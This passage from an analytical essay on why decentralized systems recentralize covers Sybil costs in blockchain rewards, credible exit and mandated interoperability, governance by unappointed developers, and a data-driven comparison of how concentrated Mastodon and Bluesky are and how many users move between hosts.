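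*Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) identifies a deeper problem: a large participant can pose as many small ones. Suppose one participant has 100 units of computing power, another has 1, and the chance of earning a reward is proportional to the square root of a participant's power. Their weights are then 10 and 1, so the larger participant earns 91% of the rewards instead of 99%. The smaller one grows faster relative to its size and gradually catches up. But if the larger participant splits its power among 100 accounts with 1 unit each, their combined weight is 100, and it earns 99% again.

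Preventing this would require one person to pay more to run 100 nodes than 100 people would pay in total to run one each. Kwon and colleagues call the difference a Sybil cost. A registration fee for every node does not create one, because the 100 people would pay the same total. The designers could instead reduce rewards as the number of nodes rises to discourage splitting, but participants would then earn more by pooling their power in fewer nodes.

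The paper turns this into a theorem. It calls a system (m, ε, δ)-decentralized if at least m participants run nodes and the most powerful has no more than 1 + ε times the power of the participant at the δ-th percentile. Full decentralization means a large m with ε and δ both zero, so that everyone has the same power. A system will get there if it meets four conditions:

- at least m nodes make a profit
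- participants do not gain by pooling their power in fewer nodes
- participants do not gain by splitting their power among several nodes
- the gap between the most powerful node and the node at the δ-th percentile shrinks until it is within the limit

The square-root rule satisfies all four with a suitable Sybil cost. Without such a cost, only a reward proportional to power removes every incentive to pool or split, but proportional rewards do not reliably close the gap. This resembles the case where g is 1 and an early lead tends to last.

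The chance of reaching equality then depends on how unequal the participants are at the start. In one calculation, the participant at the chosen percentile starts with a ten-thousandth of the richest participant's power, and no one can gain more than a tenth of the richest participant's starting power in one step. Under those assumptions, the chance that the two ever become equal is below about 1 in 100,000. In the Bitcoin pool that Kwon and colleagues examined, the median miner had about one sixteen-thousandth of the largest miner's power.

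The theorem assumes that participants seek the highest profit, that they all reinvest at the same rate and that nobody verifies who they are. A trusted organization could check identities to create a Sybil cost, but people would then depend on that organization, which could refuse them. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether a blockchain could create a Sybil cost without such an organization.

The theorem's standard for full decentralization is also much stricter than avoiding recentralization. If a hundred operators each had about 1% of the power and a few hobbyists had a millionth of that, the system would fail it, although its HHI would be only about 100. The theorem gives a strong reason to expect unequal power on blockchains that anyone can join, but it does not show that one or a few participants must end up in control.

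### Why outcomes differ

Increasing returns are common, but many markets have several lasting competitors. Some of this variety is consistent with Arthur's theory. He suggested that road transport might dominate freight in one country and rail in another because of chance events early on, even if both had similar costs at the start. By the same logic, different web hosting companies could lead in different countries. It would be harder to explain a country where no company leads.

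But Arthur also described conditions in which no winner emerges. Competing technologies can share a market if the gains from size level off, as they do in the server example after about 10,000 users, or if users' needs differ enough. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton. Size can also raise costs. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out, and cheap electricity for Bitcoin mining may be scarce in the same way.

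Later work adds to these conditions. Li, Tan and Zhou (2008), in *Analysis of Scale Effects in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, found that a larger file-sharing network offers more content and uses fewer resources for transfers, but more for searches. Lamberson, in *Winner-take-all or long tail?*, simulated customers who quickly rule out most products before comparing the rest. Many small products usually survived alongside the large ones, even with increasing returns. *Time-invariant degree growth in preferential attachment network models* (2020) shows that no node can take over a growing network if nodes become less attractive with age.

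These results weaken Rosenthal's final step, from higher profits for large participants to domination by a few. That step holds only if the advantage of size continues up to the size of the whole market. He gives good reasons to think that large miners have lower costs than small ones, but he does not show that a miner with 40% of the network has lower costs than one with 10%. Without such figures, we can predict from his argument that very small operators will disappear more confidently than we can predict how many large ones will remain.

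People can also use several services at once, whereas in Arthur's model each person chooses one and keeps it. Someone who joins a small social network can keep their account on a large one, so the small network can grow without anyone leaving the large one. The figures in Rosenthal's talk suggest that this is common. In 2024 Facebook claimed 3 billion monthly users, and Instagram and WhatsApp claimed 2 billion each. Those numbers add up to most of the world's population, so many people must have been using more than one. But Meta owned all three services, so someone who used them all still depended on one operator.

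## The view that rules and design decide who ends up in control

A third group of writers thinks that decentralized systems recentralize under some rules and not others. People choose these rules, which include what the law lets a large operator refuse, what the software lets a user take away, and who may change either. On this view, two systems with similar users and similar costs can differ in how concentrated they become, whereas they would end up about equally concentrated if effort and economies of scale decided the outcome.

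Engineers and competition lawyers who take this view mostly ask whether users can leave an operator, while governance scholars ask who makes a system's decisions and whether anyone can hold those people accountable.

### The limits of a technical standard

Mark Nottingham began drafting RFC 9518, his memo on centralization, while he was a member of the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior Internet engineers. In *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?* (2023), he recalls that his initial optimism soon faded. A standard has no effect unless someone implements it.

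He defines centralization as exclusive control, which leaves out the single cable or server whose failure stops a service, because engineers can fix that by adding a second one. A company that adds backups can still be the only party in charge. He also excludes cases where one country controls a function for the whole Internet, though he finds them equally worrying.

Nottingham thinks that some centralization does good, for several reasons:

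- Some functions need a single authority. Two computers could end up with the same Internet address if nobody coordinated the allocation.
- Two people who want to chat directly usually need a third party to help their devices find each other.
- Large operators can do some work far more cheaply, such as storing copies of websites close to their readers.
- Specialists can give risky work, such as processing card payments, the attention it requires.
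- A central body can enforce rules that a community wants, for example by moderating posts.

The root of the Domain Name System would score 10,000 on the HHI, the maximum for market concentration, but most people benefit from that centralization. Nottingham worries most about centralization that people do not generally consider necessary or useful, that is not accountable to anyone, or that favors parties competitors cannot displace.

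Designers who want to avoid that kind of centralization have tried three main strategies. One is federation, which lets people choose a server but doesn't make servers cheap to run or require operators to keep exchanging messages. Anti-spam measures have made mail servers steadily harder to run, so people leave the job to specialists. Many of the largest chat services that use XMPP don't let their users message people on other services.

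In distributed consensus, many participants who do not trust each other jointly keep one record, as on a blockchain. This spreads out the work, but a few people can still make the design decisions. When Ethereum replaced mining in 2022 with a method that uses far less electricity, moving the whole network required a coordinated effort. Nottingham says most people consider that coordination benign, but that it was still centralized.

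Operational governance puts a body that represents the affected parties in charge of something they all depend on. ICANN governs domain names this way, and a forum of browser makers and certificate companies governs the certificates that prove a website's identity. Nottingham thinks such bodies suit only very limited functions. They are hard to set up, and the companies they oversee may capture them.

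Standards bodies cannot stop companies from building closed services on open protocols, and companies have done so on almost every protocol the Internet uses. Withholding approval from a new standard would not stop them either, so Nottingham opposes requiring every standard to pass a centralization review. He concludes that decentralized standards may be necessary to avoid centralization but cannot be sufficient, because centralization often has commercial or legal causes.

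Rules and design can still remove particular powers. On the early web, a network company could insert a machine between a reader and a website, and the machine could see and alter every page. Encrypted connections now let such a machine see only basic routing information unless the reader or the website deliberately lets it in. This is good evidence that design matters, since network companies lost a power over nearly everyone and hardly any users had to do anything. But the network companies did not become smaller or more numerous, and they can still block a site.

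### Credible exit

Nottingham's main recommendation is that standards should make it easy to switch operators. Credible exit has four requirements:

- portable identity, meaning a name and secret keys that the operator cannot take back
- portable data, in a format that other services can use
- portable contacts, so that the people one knows can still be reached
- somewhere to go, meaning at least one independent operator that will accept all of this

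Gordon Brander, who predicted that control returns one layer up, argues that people need their identity, data and contacts together. Muni Town's *Digital Identity* summarizes his reasons. Someone who can take her posts but not her contacts has to start again with no audience. If she can take both but the operator owns her name, the operator can lock her out before she leaves. Nottingham adds that people also need alternatives, because portability is no use to someone with only one provider to choose from.

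Muni Town compares credible exit to changing mobile carriers. Customers can keep their telephone number when they switch because regulators in many countries require carriers to release it. The telephone network did not provide this ability on its own.

Several services come close to credible exit. Brander's *Credible exit* (2022) points out that the owner of a domain name can move a website to another host and redirect the name without visitors noticing. Software developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code, can copy their code elsewhere, but not their accounts or their discussions of bugs. When Hic et Nunc, a marketplace for digital art, shut down, other people had to rebuild it, but they did most of that within days because its records were on a public blockchain.

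Brander says exit is often imperfect because people can take only what a protocol describes, and an app gains features faster than any protocol can describe them. This follows from Marlinspike's argument about speed. A downloaded copy of someone's data also goes out of date as soon as they post again. Brander suggests making the most important thing portable and accepting some loss of the rest.

Contacts raise a harder problem because a list of friends is also information about those friends. A rule that helps people leave can therefore expose data about others who never agreed to share it. Facebook made it easy to take data about friends elsewhere until the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data about millions of people through an app their friends had used.

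Credible exit is a lower standard than dispersal. *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* argues that the social network Bluesky is not meaningfully decentralized but is aiming for credible exit. Bluesky is therefore a useful test of whether the lower standard is enough.

### Requiring large operators to connect

An operator that profits from keeping its users has little reason to let them leave. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, argues that the law should force operators to do so. Nottingham cites his 2019 essay on "adversarial interoperability", which means making a product that works with an existing one without its maker's permission. Doctorow says large technology companies grew partly by doing this to older companies, then used the law to stop newcomers from doing it to them. Network effects bring people to a platform, but they stay because leaving is hard, and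 the law helps keep it hard.

He therefore wants lawmakers to make the largest platforms exchange messages with competitors, and to bar platforms from suing people who build compatible tools. He thinks the second change is necessary because a company that faces only a mandate will look for ways to comply badly.

Under such a law, the larger of the two chat services in the earlier example could no longer attract newcomers by withdrawing, so it would have to compete on something other than its size.

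Nottingham also argues that regulators can compel companies to adopt a standard, though engineers often object that nobody can. His example is the European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022. But he warns that regulators may write rules that conflict with how the Internet works if engineers do not help them, and he admits that the cost of taking part in standards work favors large companies.

A connected network can still have a dominant operator. *Failure modes for decentralized systems* gives the example of the Bell System, which controlled the vast majority of American telephone lines even though independent companies' networks connected to it. Its dominance also restricted what those companies could do with their own networks. Mandated interoperability removes a large operator's advantage of having more people to talk to, but not its advantage of lower costs. It should therefore work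 best in services where costs stop falling once a provider reaches a moderate size.

### Decisions by people nobody appointed

On September 17, 2018, five developers of Bitcoin software learned of a serious bug. They told four others, one of whom realized that it was worse than originally reported. An attacker could use it to crash other people's Bitcoin programs and also to create coins beyond the fixed limit of 21 million. In *Deconstructing "Decentralization"*, Walch (2019) reports that at most eleven people knew of the second danger when the group decided to release a repair and tell the public only about the first. They contacted the head of a large mining pool, which installed the repair within twenty minutes. They disclosed the rest three days later.

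Walch, a law professor, objects to calling the system decentralized when fewer than a dozen people could make such a decision in secret. She does not criticize the developers, who may well have saved the currency. A few months earlier, William Hinman, a senior official at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, had said he saw no central party whose efforts determined Bitcoin's success. He also said that sales of Ethereum's currency were not securities transactions, partly because of the network's "decentralized structure".

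His view mattered in practice because securities law requires someone to make disclosures to investors. Walch writes of a "Veil of Decentralization" that protects developers and large miners much as limited liability protects a company's owners. Injured customers can at least sue a company, but a blockchain is not a legal person, so if a court also believes that nobody runs it, they may have no one to sue.

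Developers' power has limits, though, because they cannot make anyone install their software. In 2016 a hacker took about $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of Ethereum to take the money back, and went ahead with it after a poll in which few people voted. Most of the network adopted it, but a minority refused and kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. This left them with a smaller network that was easier to attack, and in January 2019 someone gained a majority of its mining power and stole over $1 million.

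In *Decentralization* (2019), the media scholar Nathan Schneider makes a broader version of Walch's argument. He thinks the word "decentralization" mainly draws attention to whatever has been dispersed and away from where power now lies. In 2018 Civil, a journalism project based on Ethereum, promised that eventually no single company would oversee it, while one company was organizing nearly everything. Schneider even calls recentralization an illusion. In many cases, he writes, the center only moved, and people failed to notice because they were busy talking about decentralization.

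If so, such systems are not evidence of recentralization. Schneider's description seems right about Civil and about Bitcoin's software, which a small group has always maintained, but it fits email badly. He himself describes how email began with many operators, when early users had accounts on their own institutions' computers, and how a handful of companies later came to dominate it.

The idea that a supposedly leaderless system hides its leaders is older than any of these networks. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Jo Freeman (1972) applied it to the American women's liberation movement, where many groups refused to have officers or formal rules. She argued that every group develops a structure, whether it wants one or not. Without official channels, members who are friends talk between meetings, agree on things and in effect decide for everyone. Outsiders can't take part because they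 don't know how decisions are made. The group can't take away the friends' power because it never gave it to them. Freeman wrote that "structurelessness becomes a way of masking power" and that its keenest advocates were usually those with the most power.

Freeman thought informal groups were inevitable and often useful. She wanted groups to choose people for specific tasks, make them answer to those who chose them, rotate the jobs, and share information and resources widely. *The Tyranny of Tyranny*, a 1974 reply, accepted that she wrote in good faith but called the essay destructive and accused it of distorting what the groups were trying to do. Both sides relied on their experience of the movement rather than on any count of who decided what.

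Nottingham cites Freeman's essay when he discusses blockchains, and the Bitcoin developers fit her description closely. But formal rules alone do not solve the problem. Anyone can see who has power over the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, which is an improvement on Freeman's groups of friends, but its written rules allocate votes in proportion to tokens, so the largest holders have control.

### Rules that act against accumulation

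Seth Frey, who studies how communities govern themselves, thinks designers rely too much on optional features. In *Why decentralization is always ripe for co-optation*, he observes that when a tool is available to everyone, those who already dominate can usually exploit it faster than others. His example is decentralized identity, a technology meant to prove that each account belongs to a different person while keeping that person's details private. A government or company could adopt the proof of uniqueness and leave out the privacy. He argues that because most developers will not choose the option that empowers users, a system has to counter accumulation by design, as taxes do.

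Sports leagues have such rules because one-sided games bore spectators. In the National Basketball Association (NBA), the draft gives the weakest teams a better chance at the best new players, a salary cap limits what teams can spend on players, and a luxury tax penalizes those that spend too much.

But Frey's own research casts doubt on how well this works. *Super groups or fair leagues?* (Sawyer and Frey, 2025) analyzed more than 60,000 games in four professional basketball leagues. Sawyer and Frey counted loops, in which team A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If coin tosses decided every game, a quarter of all sets of three teams would form a loop, and if the better team always won, none would. Loops became rarer over time relative to a random baseline, so the teams had probably become less evenly matched. Sawyer and Frey concluded that the rich can get richer even under a powerful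 administrator who wants to prevent it.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Parity and Predictability of Competitions* (2006) measured how often the weaker team won and found that American football had become dramatically more balanced. It attributed the change to revenue sharing, the draft and harder schedules for strong teams. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) used a similar measure and found no clear long-term trend in basketball or ice hockey. *When Do Sports Leagues Stop Being Competitive?* (2026) found that the NBA alternated between balanced and unbalanced periods from 2004 to 2024, whereas English football's Premier League, which has no draft, became more unequal and stayed that way.

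A trend within regulated leagues cannot show how unequal the teams would have become without the rules, and comparing two leagues in different sports cannot isolate the effect of a draft. Together, the results suggest that rules against accumulation can work but often do not.

Leagues are also an unusually favorable case because even the strongest team needs opponents, so it has some interest in keeping them competitive. A dominant email provider or mining pool does not need its small rivals and might gain if they closed.

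### Who enforces the rules

A rule against accumulation needs someone to apply it, and whoever applies it becomes a new center. Quadratic voting, Frey's one tentative example of a web3 technology that resists concentration, has this problem. The cost of votes rises with the square of their number, so one person with 10,000 credits can buy 100 votes, while a hundred people with 100 credits each can buy ten votes each, or 1,000 in total. But the rich voter can also get 1,000 votes by splitting his credits among a hundred false accounts. Kwon and colleagues identified the same problem in blockchain rewards, and the obvious remedy is again an organization that checks identities and can therefore exclude people.

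Schneider answers that not all central authorities are alike. He argues that the U.S. Federal Reserve, for all its faults, is more accountable to the public than the miners of the currency meant to replace it. Elected politicians choose the Fed's governors and it publishes the minutes of its meetings, while nobody elected the miners. He adds that central antitrust authorities have long helped keep markets dispersed. New Public's *A visual guide to decentralization* makes a similar point about public parks, where visitors mostly keep order among themselves but publicly funded institutions maintain and police the grounds.

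The reply is partly persuasive, because people often cannot choose to have no center, and if Freeman is right, they never can. But a center can become less accountable. Schneider recounts that governments later weakened antitrust rules in the name of freeing markets, and that wealth and political influence then became more concentrated than before. The reply also will not satisfy people who adopted Bitcoin because they distrust governments, since it depends on the institution they wanted to avoid.

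The danger also depends on what powers the enforcer needs. A regulator that orders a large chat service to connect with its competitors deals with a few companies and does not need to read messages or close accounts. An organization that verifies every voter, however, can exclude any of them. Rules aimed at the largest operators therefore seem safer than rules that require someone to identify every user.

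If this view is right, networks with similar costs but different rules should end up with different levels of concentration. An operator that has most of a network's users should also treat them better once they can take their names, data and contacts elsewhere, and should lose a noticeable number of them if it does not.

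## Does being able to leave restrain an operator? The record of federated social media

*The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (Légitime and Suresh, 2026) calls Mastodon and Bluesky the two most popular decentralized social platforms. Both let people change operators and keep their followers. According to an essay on Techdirt, this should matter because a company has no reason to treat its users well if they would have to give up too much to go elsewhere. The argument works only if people can leave with what they need and the operator behaves better because they can, and the second condition is much harder to check than the first.

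### A post on Mastodon

Suppose Alice has an account on one Mastodon server and Ben, who follows her, has an account on another. When Alice publishes a post, her server stores it and sends a copy to every server where she has a follower. Ben's server puts its copy in his timeline. If he replies, his server sends the reply to hers. The servers follow a protocol called ActivityPub, which several other programs also use, and people call the whole network the fediverse.

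Email works in much the same way, and the method needs few computing resources. If Alice has followers on five servers, only those five receive her post, even if the network has tens of thousands. Christine Lemmer-Webber, who co-wrote ActivityPub, points out in *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* that a hobbyist's computer the size of a paperback can run a server for a family. The drawback is that no server has the whole conversation, so someone who reads Alice's post on another server sees only the replies that have reached that server.

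Alice's server does everything for her, so its administrator has a lot of power over her. The administrator can read her direct messages and decides which other servers she can exchange posts with. Légitime and Suresh describe such networks as centralized within each server but decentralized across servers.

Administrators often use the power to block. Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion*, studied 5,413 Mastodon servers from August 2023 to July 2024. About 932 of them blocked other servers, and about 4,848 were blocked. According to the paper, these blocks isolate servers that break common norms, without any central authority. But a block covers every account on a server, so if Ben's administrator blocks Alice's server, Ben stops seeing her posts even if neither of them did anything wrong.

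Alice's account name includes the name of her server, as an email address does. To leave, she has to open a new account elsewhere. According to *Seamless Account Portability Across Servers*, by the investment research firm Sacra, she can move her followers to the new account but not her posts or pictures. If the server shuts down before she moves, she loses the followers as well.

### A post on Bluesky

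Bluesky began as a project inside Twitter and is now an independent company. Its protocol, the AT Protocol, divides the work of a Mastodon server among several services, which different operators can run. Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2024), in *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, describe the parts. A post from Alice reaches Ben in four steps:

1. Alice's app sends the post to her account server, which signs it with her key and stores it with everything else she has made public. (The official name is "personal data server".)
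2. A relay collects new posts from all the account servers and sends them out as a single stream.
3. An indexing service, officially an "AppView", reads the stream and builds a database of who follows whom and which posts answer which.
4. Ben's app asks the indexing service for his timeline and displays it.

Ben can also subscribe to feeds and labelers, which anyone can run. Feeds choose and order posts, and labelers mark posts so that his app can hide them.

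Because the index covers the whole network, Ben sees every reply to Alice's post. But the index can only use what is public. Even the list of people Alice has blocked is public, because every indexing service needs it to enforce her blocks. Direct messages do not fit this design, so they all pass through the company, which does not encrypt them end to end.

Alice's identity is separate from all these services. She has a permanent identifier, and a shared directory records which account server she uses and which keys can authorize a change. Her visible name is a domain name, such as one ending in bsky.social, and she can replace it. To move, she copies her data to another account server and updates her entry in the directory. Her followers follow the identifier, so they don't have to do anything.

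| What Alice keeps | Mastodon | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Name | No, because it includes the old server's name | Only if she uses her own domain |
| Followers | Yes, if she transfers them to the new account | Yes |
| Posts and pictures | No | Yes |
| Account, if the old server has already shut down | No | Yes, if she had her own key and a backup |

Bluesky therefore comes much closer to credible exit, although it still called moving a "potentially destructive operation" when it began to let people return to its servers in September 2025. People can also move back and forth between the two networks and keep their followers by using Bounce, a tool described in New Social's *Bounce Update*.

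### How concentrated the two networks are

Recent figures for Mastodon are scarce. *Decentralization Scoring System (v1.0)*, an anonymous tally from 2025, gave the largest server, mastodon.social, about 42.7% of Mastodon's users. That share alone would add 1,823 to the HHI, just enough to make the network highly concentrated by the Justice Department's current standard. The total could exceed the older threshold of 2,500 only if at least one other server had more than a tenth of the users. A later version put mastodon.social's share at about 40%, which adds only 1,600, so Mastodon is near the current standard's threshold.

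Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds*, which counts entries in the identity directory, estimated that Bluesky's own servers had 69.5 million accounts on September 7, 2026. The largest independent operators, Blacksky and Eurosky, had about 42,000 and 31,500. Bluesky had about 99.8% of the accounts on the servers that Sifa names, for an HHI of about 9,960, far above the usual thresholds for high concentration. Both figures exclude tens of millions of junk identities, nearly all from one spam server where none of the accounts works. Counting them as users would make Bluesky's share appear to be only 61%.

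Many of the 69.5 million accounts are dormant, so Bluesky's share of active accounts could be lower, but not by much. The independent servers that Sifa names have about 129,000 accounts in total, and Bluesky's mobile app had about 10.7 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026. Even if all 129,000 accounts were active, they would make up only about 1.2% of the 10.7 million, and the HHI would still be about 9,760.

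Commentators have also quoted Bluesky as saying in October 2025 that 99.99% of users relied on its infrastructure. That figure probably covers more kinds of dependence than the 99.8% figure, since someone with an account on Eurosky who reads posts in Bluesky's app still relies on Bluesky. The two figures therefore don't show that reliance on Bluesky fell.

Are We Decentralized Yet? scores both networks, but it counts monthly active users for the fediverse and roughly everyone active since November 2023 for Bluesky's protocol. The gap between the scores is too wide for this difference in method to change which network comes out as more concentrated.

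The network that is easier to leave is therefore more concentrated. This suggests that easy exit isn't enough to disperse users, but the two networks also started differently. According to *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), Bluesky already had more than 3 million registered users in January 2024, around when outsiders could first run account servers. Account hosting on Bluesky has never been dispersed, so its concentration is not a case of recentralization. Mastodon has had many independent servers and one very large one, which is closer to recentralization, but the large server's share in a single year can't show whether it is gaining.

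Bluesky's feeds and labelers look quite different. Balduf and colleagues had found more than 40,000 feeds by spring 2024. Outsiders were issuing most of the labels within two months of Bluesky letting them run labelers. Feeds and labelers are cheap to set up, and a person can try one without moving anything.

### What a full copy costs

Lemmer-Webber denies that Bluesky is decentralized mainly because of the cost of running the relay and the index. She compares Mastodon to a postal service that delivers letters to people's houses, and Bluesky to one that puts everyone's letters in a single heap at the post office, where anyone looking for replies to a letter has to sort through the whole heap.

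Suppose 1,000 people each write one post and each has followers on five servers. Mastodon's method would take 5,000 deliveries. If each person ran a full copy of a network like Bluesky, every post would have to reach every copy, which would take a million deliveries. Doubling the number of people would double the first figure and quadruple the second.

Nobody expects everyone to run a full copy, so the resources needed to run one more copy matter more in practice. A relay needed about 1 terabyte of storage in July 2024 and 5 terabytes by November, when Lemmer-Webber wrote. Its operator must also filter out spam and illegal material from the entire network. She concluded that a large corporation would probably always have to be at the center.

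Bryan Newbold, an engineer at Bluesky, conceded much of this. In his *Reply on Bluesky and Decentralization* (2024), he put the storage needed at about 16 terabytes and agreed that nearly everyone was on Bluesky's servers. But he said the design was never meant to run on phones or hobbyists' computers. Bluesky wanted complete conversations and prompt notifications, as on a centralized platform, and these currently require large indexes. He also thinks that somebody will build a large index of any successful public network, whatever the network's designers intend. He therefore prefers to aim for credible exit, with a protocol that gives competitors the same data so that people can replace the index if its operator misbehaves.

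He suggested that nonprofits could run such services and named Wikipedia and the Internet Archive, among others. Lemmer-Webber (2024) replied in *Re: Re: Bluesky and Decentralization* that most of these organizations have budgets far beyond what a neighborhood group could raise.

They also disagreed about how to define decentralization. Newbold borrowed a definition from Nottingham's memo, by which a system is decentralized if "complete reliance upon a single point is not always required". Lemmer-Webber called this incredibly weak and said any definition should mention power. This disagreement matters little, since both accept that almost everyone relies on Bluesky and both want people to be able to leave it.

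Lemmer-Webber's figures for relays are now out of date. In 2025 a new version of the protocol let relays check that an update was genuine without keeping a copy of every account. Slides from that year, *Interoperation in the AT Protocol Ecosystem*, put the cost of a full relay at $34 a month, which a hobbyist can afford, and of an independent index of the whole network at $200, which a small club can afford. The price of machines therefore cannot explain why 99.8% of accounts remain with one company.

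But these prices don't include moderators or lawyers, and a server with few users costs less than one that serves millions. One independent index, Zeppelin, had already closed by autumn 2025, according to Bluesky's *Protocol Check-in (Fall 2025)* (2025).

### Whether copies are the right thing to count

Abramov (2026) argues in *There Are No Instances in atproto* that asking how many copies of Bluesky exist is a category error. A Mastodon server, which users call an instance, combines storage with an app, so the only way to decentralize Mastodon is to run more servers. Bluesky's protocol separates the two. People keep their posts with a host, and any number of apps can read those posts, as Google Reader once read blogs. Abramov thinks a second full copy of Bluesky's database is about as useful as a second Google Reader. He would ask instead whether people are moving to other hosts and whether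 they are making and trying new apps.

Abramov is right that storage and apps are different layers and need separate answers. Hardly anyone has moved their storage, but the answer for apps is encouraging. People use the same accounts for Leaflet, which publishes long articles, for Skylight, which shows videos, and for Tangled, where programmers share code and which hosts about 30,800 accounts itself.

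Abramov also undervalues the extra copies. The operator of an index decides what its users can see, so people who dislike those decisions need another index. Storing their own posts elsewhere won't help. He mentions that Blacksky set up a full copy, and gives the need for a different approach to moderation as an example of why people do this.

### Who has left, and where they went

Blacksky is a community for Black users that grew up on Bluesky and then built its own infrastructure. It runs several account servers, moderates its own community, and by October 2025 was running a relay for the whole network with software it wrote itself. It also has the full index that Abramov mentions, so it has its own version of every service in the four steps above. It is the best evidence that a group can leave the Bluesky company and still talk to everyone on the network.

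Eurosky, which a Dutch nonprofit runs on European servers, launched its own app, mu, in April 2026. In *Why we moved our Bluesky data to Eurosky*, the Amsterdam institute Waag Futurelab says it wanted more digital autonomy as large technology companies gained power, and wanted its data in Europe. It does not report any mistreatment by Bluesky.

Sifa has counted 21,853 accounts that moved off Bluesky's servers and 296 that moved onto them. Eurosky gained 14,717 accounts from other hosts and lost 127. Blacksky gained 3,784 from other hosts, so most of its 42,000 accounts must have started there. The people who moved exercised credible exit, and by the protocol's design they kept their identities, posts and followers.

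People who set up their own servers were much more likely to leave them than Eurosky's users were to leave Eurosky. Self-hosted servers gained 2,596 accounts and lost 440. This fits Marlinspike's view that most people do not want to run servers, although some of the 440 may have been developers trying things out.

Only about one account in 3,200 has moved away from Bluesky's servers. bskycheck's *Bluesky User Count (Live) & Stats* recorded about 23,400 new accounts a day in the week before December 2, 2026, which is more than the total number that had moved away by September.

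Far more people have stopped using Bluesky than have moved to another host. Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months* quotes figures from the analytics company Similarweb showing that the app averaged 22.1 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2024 and 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026. That fall of 11.4 million is about 500 monthly users for every account that moved to another host. Lagidze (2026) points out in *Bluesky lost half its active users* that the figures cover only the mobile app, so they miss people who use the website. They would also count someone who switched to mu or Blacksky's app as a loss, but those operators are much too small to account for the fall.

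So most of the users Bluesky lost left the way people could already leave Twitter. That kind of departure can also restrain a company, but it doesn't depend on the protocol, and people who leave this way lose the contacts that credible exit is supposed to protect.

### Leaving when the operator objects

Everyone who has moved so far has done so with Bluesky's help. Newbold set a harder test by repeating a saying from inside the company, "the company is a future adversary". He did not want people's trust in Bluesky to depend on who worked there, since teams change. In 2026 Jay Graber, the chief executive whom Lemmer-Webber had praised for her sincerity, gave up the job. Toni Schneider replaced her, first temporarily and then, as PPC Land's *Bluesky drops interim tag as Schneider becomes permanent CEO* (2026) reports, permanently.

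A hostile Bluesky could make leaving difficult in several ways, the first of which is through its control of users' keys. Bluesky's account servers hold the keys of nearly all their users, because most people would lose a key or let someone steal it. A person who stops trusting Bluesky therefore has to ask Bluesky to carry out the move. Lemmer-Webber thought the company would keep control of her identity even after she left. Newbold corrected her, explaining that anyone who moves can replace all of the company's keys, and that after 72 hours the company cannot reverse the change. But he agreed that the vast majority of accounts had no key outside the company's control. Leaving a hostile Bluesky would therefore work for the few people who had set up such a key beforehand.

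Names are another weakness. Balduf and colleagues found in 2024 that the vast majority of users had names ending in bsky.social, which belong to the company. If a user left, Bluesky could give her name to somebody else. Her followers would still follow the right account, but anyone who looked her up by her old name might find an impostor.

The company also runs the identity directory and could refuse to record a move. Independent developers keep copies of the directory, so they would notice if Bluesky altered old entries, but they cannot make it accept new ones. Bluesky announced in *Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC) Directory Organization* (September 2025) that a new Swiss association would take over the directory and set its policies. *When the Communities Showed Up* (2026), a report on a developers' conference, says that the association legally exists. In September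 2026, however, Sifa still listed Bluesky as the directory's operator and the transfer as a plan.

The transfer would move a real power from Bluesky to the association, which everyone would then depend on. Lemmer-Webber compared the idea to a second ICANN.

Someone whose account server disappears also needs a copy of her data. Relays used to keep one, but they stopped after a change that made them cheaper to run. In March 2026 Bluesky granted $20,000 to a developer known as fig to build a public mirror called Hubble and run it for a year. According to *Introducing Hubble* (fig, 2026), the mirror will copy the public records of more than 43 million accounts. Each record carries its owner's signature, so Hubble cannot alter it unnoticed. The mirror leaves out pictures and videos, which would take far more storage, and private settings such as muted accounts. With Hubble's copy and her own key,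 a user could move even if her old server's operator refused to cooperate. If fig cannot afford to continue after the year, Bluesky will take over the mirror and would then control the backup that people might need to leave its service.

On April 16, 2026, an attack overloaded Bluesky's systems, and its website, app and feeds were down for more than 13 hours, which gave some idea of what dependence on Bluesky means in practice. According to Nighthaven (2026), in *AppView-less Does Not Mean Decentralized*, Leaflet kept working because it gets articles from account servers without using Bluesky's index. Bluesky hosts nearly all the accounts, so Nighthaven can't be right to take this as proof that account hosting is effectively dispersed. More likely, the attack left Bluesky's own account servers running.

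Red Dwarf, an app that lets people read Bluesky posts without Bluesky's index, also failed. It relied on indexes from Microcosm, a set of free services that fig runs. Nighthaven infers that Microcosm or the relay behind it had failed, and that Red Dwarf's users had only swapped one operator they couldn't do without for another. The cause is uncertain, because Nighthaven assumes that Microcosm depended on Bluesky's relay, but fig had written a month earlier that Microcosm ran several relays of its own. Either way, moving an account protects its owner's posts, but reading other people's posts still requires a working index, and Nighthaven knew of no app that could switch between indexes.

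### Whether any of this has restrained Bluesky

Bluesky has behaved much as a restrained company would. It let people return after leaving, promised not to use its patents aggressively, paid for the mirror and began to give up the directory. Lemmer-Webber criticizes Bluesky but supports credible exit because she expects it to push the company to stay true to its aims. She also expects the company's venture capital investors to push it away from those aims.

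But the company had adopted credible exit as a goal before its users had anywhere else to go, so its founders' intentions explain its conduct at least as well as fear of losing users does. The departures were also too few to worry the company, which lost about 500 times as many users for other reasons, perhaps boredom or the appeal of Threads.

Being able to leave can restrain an operator even if hardly anyone leaves. A shop with one competitor across the street may keep its prices low and never lose a customer. For this to be true of Bluesky, its managers would have to believe that many people would move if it treated them badly. The best evidence would be a decision that they reversed, or never took, for that reason. None of the events above includes such a decision. Waag Futurelab left because of where its data was and who might control it one day, and Bluesky changed nothing to win it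 back.

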